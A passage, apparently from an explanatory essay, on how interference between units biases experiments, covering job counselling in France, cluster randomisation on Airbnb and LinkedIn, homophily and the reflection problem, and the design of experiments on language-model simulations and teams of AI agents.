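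These figures are uncertain. The loss of 2.1 points is significant only at the 10% level, and the gain of 0.4 is not significant. If people with counselling were displacing others, losses should also be greater where more people received offers, but the data show no clear sign of this. Crépon and colleagues point out that such a pattern would have been hard to detect. Eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers, so increasing the share of them offered counselling from 25% to 75% meant offering it to less than 10% more of the people competing for jobs.

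The evidence of displacement was strongest in depressed areas during the recession of 2008, and there was no sign of it elsewhere. This makes sense if employers in a weak market have a fixed number of vacancies, so that a better job search mainly changes who fills them. When employers would hire more people, counselling one person does little harm to the others, and an ordinary trial gives roughly the right answer.

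Other researchers have also found little interference. Crépon and colleagues cite a study of Britain's New Deal for young unemployed people, in which living in an area with the programme had no significant effect on young people who didn't take part. They also cite an experiment in an online labour market, where giving some workers short jobs did little to displace the others. But in such studies, the share of people treated in each market was not random, so the markets may have differed in other ways.

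Counselling had no lasting benefit even for the people who received it. After a year, those offered counselling were no more likely to have a stable job than those who weren't.

### Fees on Airbnb

In *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025) measured interference on Airbnb. For six days in March 2019, the company charged guests higher fees on some of 2.6 million listings and lower fees on the others. A guest who finds one home expensive can book a similar one nearby, so the cheaper homes may gain some of the bookings that the expensive ones lose.

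The clusters were formed from records of which homes people looked at in the same session. These records approximate the interaction graph, because two homes compete only if the same guests consider both. Owners seem to pay little attention to one another. Over a month, only 21% viewed the page of any home in their own area.

Holtz and colleagues then randomised fees by individual listing in a random quarter of the clusters, and by whole cluster in the rest. Higher fees appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing under individual randomisation, compared with 0.277 under cluster randomisation. The difference is about 20% of the first estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 11% to 29%. If Airbnb had relied on the individual experiment, it would have overestimated how sensitive its guests are to fees.

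The true bias is probably larger than 20%, since guests also compare homes in different clusters. The bias seemed larger where homes were plentiful and guests scarce (29%) than where the reverse was true (12%). In a town where every home will be booked anyway, other owners can't gain the bookings that one owner loses. But the two estimates are too imprecise to establish a difference.

The clustered estimate of the fee's effect needed three times as many listings as the other estimate to reach almost the same standard error. Holtz and colleagues discuss two alternatives. A marketplace can randomise both buyers and sellers and apply the treatment only when a treated buyer meets a treated seller, but this doesn't work for treatments such as a tool that helps sellers set prices. It can also switch the whole market back and forth between the old and new versions. That suits markets that clear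 quickly, but many Airbnb guests search for days or weeks before they book, so they would see both versions.

### News feeds on LinkedIn

The Airbnb design follows one that Saveski, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2017) described in *Detecting Network Effects*. They tested two changes to LinkedIn's news feed and measured how often users engaged with it. The first experiment lasted two weeks and covered 20% of users, half of them randomised individually and half in clusters. The second lasted four weeks and covered 36%.

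In both experiments, the new feed appeared more beneficial under cluster randomisation, as one would expect if active users give their contacts more to read. But the gap between the two methods was not statistically significant in the first experiment (p = 0.15). In the second, Saveski and colleagues report a significant gap only after adjusting for how active users had been before the experiment (p = 0.048, compared with p = 0.26 without the adjustment).

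That last figure is doubtful, because Saveski and colleagues also report that the adjustment reduced both the gap and its standard deviation by a factor of 1.8. The p-value depends on the ratio of the two, so it should have stayed at 0.26. At least one of the published numbers must be wrong, so the LinkedIn results are only suggestive.

The first experiment also does not show that interference was absent. Only 29% of connections fell within its clusters, and only 21% in the second experiment, so cluster randomisation could have removed only part of any bias. LinkedIn has hundreds of millions of members and billions of connections, and no way of dividing the members into clusters would keep most of those connections within a cluster.

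### When friends are alike for other reasons

Researchers can't always run an experiment, and those who look for influence in existing data may find it where there is none. In *The Spread of Obesity in a Large Social Network over 32 Years* (2007), Christakis and Fowler found that a person's chance of becoming obese rose by 57% if a friend became obese. Friends may influence each other's eating, but people also choose friends who resemble them, a tendency called homophily.

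Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, start with the question parents ask, "If your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" If Joey and his friend Ian both jump, Joey may have inspired Ian, they may have become friends because both like thrills, or they may both have been on a bridge that was about to collapse. Stopping Joey would help prevent Ian from jumping only if Joey influences him.

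Suppose that half of all people are thrill-seekers, who have an 80% chance of jumping in a given year, and everyone else has a 20% chance. Nobody influences anybody, but 90% of friendships are between people of the same type. Then someone whose friend jumped last year has a 64% chance of jumping this year, compared with 36% for someone whose friend didn't. A researcher who can't observe the types might conclude that a friend's example nearly doubles the chance of jumping.

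A common precaution is to compare people with the same past behaviour. Among people who jumped last year, the chance of jumping again is 75% if their friend jumped too and 55% if not. The gap shrinks but doesn't disappear, because a person's own record is an imperfect guide to their type and the friend's record adds information about it. Shalizi and Thomas prove that, in general, if a hidden trait affects both whom people befriend and what they do, data on friendships and behaviour can't separate influence from similarity without strong further assumptions. Even assuming that all the relationships between the variables are linear isn't enough.

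Measuring more traits helps only if they include the relevant ones. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study that matched users of an instant messaging service on 46 characteristics, but this matching can't account for characteristics that nobody recorded. Christakis and Fowler had relied partly on friendships that only one person reports, arguing that if similarity explained everything, each person should predict the other equally well. But Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network without any influence and still found that prediction worked better in one direction. This can happen when people named as friends differ systematically from those who name them.

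Their paper also describes an error that favours the isolated model. Suppose a fashion starts by chance among a few chess players and spreads through their friends, most of whom also play chess. A survey will show that chess players are more likely to follow the fashion, and an analyst who ignores the network may conclude that they have a natural taste for it.

Friends may also be alike because they share surroundings, such as a new fast-food restaurant near both their homes. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls this environmental confounding. Taylor and Eckles (2017), in *Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks*, recommend experiments to address both problems. A researcher can encourage randomly chosen people to take up a habit, then check whether their friends take it up more often than other people's friends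 do. Neither similarity nor shared surroundings can explain such a difference, because neither affected who was encouraged.

### Contagious height

One way to check a method is to apply it to something that can't spread. Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008), in *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches*, did this with a survey that followed several thousand American adolescents and asked them to name their friends. They used a standard analysis that predicts a person's health from a friend's health while controlling for the earlier health of both.

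Among adolescents, a friend's acne appeared to raise the odds of having acne by 62%, and a friend's headaches appeared to raise the odds of headaches by 47%. Each extra centimetre in a friend's height also appeared to add about a fifth of a centimetre to a person's own. After Cohen-Cole and Fletcher adjusted for the adolescents' shared environment, all three effects became smaller and statistically insignificant.

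The effects for acne and headaches weren't significant before the adjustment either (the confidence interval for acne ran from 9% lower odds to 189% higher), so height is the convincing example. A method that makes height look contagious isn't good evidence that obesity spreads between friends, though it may still do so.

### The reflection problem

Knowing exactly which group people belong to doesn't solve the problem. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, studied cases in which people respond to the average behaviour of a group that includes them. In a 2006 lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, he compared what he called the reflection problem to watching a person and their mirror image move together. Someone who knew nothing about optics couldn't tell whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or something else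 moves both.

For a simple version, suppose a pupil's test score is

score = own ability + β × class average score + δ × class average ability

Here β measures how much pupils respond to their classmates' results, while δ measures the benefit of having able classmates regardless of their results. Averaging this equation over the class gives an average score of (1 + δ)/(1 − β) times the average ability. Putting that back into the equation gives

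score = own ability + (β + δ)/(1 − β) × class average ability

The data reveal the combined fraction but not β and δ separately. Suppose the fraction equals 1. The table shows three of the many combinations that fit, and what each predicts for a tutoring programme that directly adds 3 points to every pupil's score without changing their ability:

| β | δ | Total gain in the average score |
|---|---|---|
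| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 6 |

All three models fit the existing scores equally well, so more data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them, but an experiment would. If a school tutors a random half of each class, the untutored pupils gain nothing in the first model, 0.5 points in the second and 1.5 in the third.

Manski's analysis also shows that a researcher who doesn't know which groups people compare themselves with can't identify those groups from behaviour alone. The same data on pupils can fit both a model in which they follow their own group and one in which they ignore it. Manski thinks this is why many economists dismiss social influence, many sociologists consider it fundamental, and the evidence has never settled the disagreement.

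### What a relational model costs

A model of n agents has up to n(n − 1) directed links, since each agent may affect every other. That is 90 links for 10 agents, 9,900 for 100 and 999,000 for 1,000. An analyst who observes 100 agents for 100 rounds has 10,000 observations from which to estimate 9,900 links, even if each link has a single fixed strength.

Analysts reduce the number of interaction strengths they must estimate by assuming that most links are absent, that all links are equally strong, or that agents fall into a few types. With five types, there are 25 strengths to estimate, one for each ordered pair, including a type's effect on itself. Any of these assumptions may be wrong, so a relational model isn't automatically more realistic than an isolated one.

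Leaving out a link can be sensible even when the link exists. Suppose the true effect of one agent on another is t, and the analyst can estimate it without bias but with a standard error of s. Leaving the link out causes a squared error of t², and including the estimate causes an average squared error of s². The simpler model is therefore more accurate on average when the effect is smaller in magnitude than its standard error.

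This rule works for a single link but can fail when applied to many. Suppose an action affects 100 others by 0.05 each, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.1. Considered individually, each link is better left out. But leaving them all out makes the predicted total wrong by 5, while including them all makes it wrong by only about 1, because the errors in the estimates partly cancel. An analyst who wants to know the total spillover should estimate it directly, as Crépon and colleagues did, rather than test each link for significance.

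A relational model may reproduce the data and still have the wrong mechanism. In Schelling's model, households with mild preferences produce sharply divided districts, but households with strong prejudices would too, so a map of the city fits both explanations. To distinguish them, one would have to see what happens after a change, such as a few families moving into a district where they are in the minority.

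### Simulations with language models

Researchers increasingly build simulated societies from language models, giving each agent a written description of a person instead of a simple rule. This makes the agents more lifelike but harder to check. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed such simulations and found that many researchers had judged them only by whether the agents' behaviour seemed believable.

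Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) did a much more careful test in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person. Because people don't always give the same answers when asked again, the researchers had participants repeat the survey two weeks later. On a large social survey, the agents matched participants' answers 85% as well as participants matched their own.

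This is good evidence about individuals, but each agent answered on its own. A simulated society also has to represent the links between agents correctly, and accurate models of individuals don't guarantee that. In the two-server experiment, for example, a simulation could have matched how often individual agents chose each server and still predicted the wrong number of completed jobs.

Simulated people may also be too alike, because copies of one model tend to give the same answers. A population simulated with one model could therefore show bank runs or fashions that would not occur in a real population. If the model's training data included a famous experiment, agents that reproduce its result may be repeating what was in the data.

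A stronger test would use groups of people whose results were unpublished when the model was trained. The researcher would adjust the simulation to fit a group's results under one arrangement of who can see or talk to whom, then change that arrangement and check whether the simulation predicts how the people's results change.

### Testing AI agents alone and together

The same designs work for AI agents, often better than for people. An experimenter can give each team its own copy of the environment, so that effects don't spill over between teams as they do between Airbnb's clusters. The experimenter can also link agents at random, which rules out homophily.

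A natural first test is to give the same task to agents working alone and to a team. The isolated prediction for a team of ten should come from combining ten actual solo runs on the same task, because multiplying average probabilities can overstate how often the team would succeed. Suppose an agent finds a security flaw 20% of the time. If ten agents succeed or fail independently, at least one finds the flaw 89% of the time. But the 20% may be an average over two equal groups of flaws, one that the model finds 40% of the time and one that it never finds. At least one of ten solo runs then finds the flaw only about 50% of the time. If a real team also succeeds 50% of the time, the shortfall from 89% comes from the flaws the model never finds, not from anything the agents did to each other.

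Further comparisons change one thing at a time:

| Comparison | What a difference would indicate |
|---|---|
| A team and the combined results of solo runs | Interaction between the agents |
| A team and a coordinator with the same information, instructions and budget | The effect of dividing up the work |
| Teams of 2, 4, 8 and 16 | Effects that don't grow in proportion to the team |
| Copies of one model and a mixture of equally capable models | Shared errors and habits |
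| The same agents with different links | The effect of who can communicate with whom |

The experiments described earlier made several of these comparisons, but they rarely held everything else equal. In the clinic experiment, for example, the team and the coordinator had different information and different instructions.

The French design can help a company decide whether to upgrade its agents. Suppose four users' assistants share a budget, and the company wants to know whether a new model serves users better. It can run teams with zero to four assistants using the new model. If the new model's only advantage is that it claims the budget sooner, it will do better than the old model in every mixed team, but four new assistants will do no better than four old ones. If the company tested only one new assistant among three old ones, it would mistake this advantage for progress, as in the marketplace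 with 100 sales.

Software also lets the experimenter measure the three terms of the decomposition separately. The experimenter records a run, changes one agent's action and replays the other agents' recorded actions, which gives the direct effect and the spillover. Repeating the run with the others free to react then gives the response effect. This method requires many repetitions because agents behave differently from run to run. It fails if a recorded action is no longer possible, such as booking a table that the first agent has now taken.

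The cost depends mainly on the number of runs. Agents in a team affect each other, so 30 runs with nine agents provide 30 independent observations, not 270. If a run can only succeed or fail and about half succeed, detecting a difference of 10 percentage points with 80% probability takes about 400 runs of each arrangement. With 30 runs of each, the difference would have to be about 36 points to be detected with the same probability. Graded scores usually need fewer runs, but an experiment that varies team size, models and links together can still be expensive. Four team sizes, three mixtures of models and three sets of links make 36 arrangements, or 1,080 runs at 30 each.

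Agents in public use meet people and other companies' agents that experimenters cannot copy. Companies face the same problem as Airbnb and have to randomise over groups that rarely compete with each other. For an agent that books restaurant tables, this could mean introducing it in some cities and not in others, then counting the empty tables and the diners who could not get a table in both groups.
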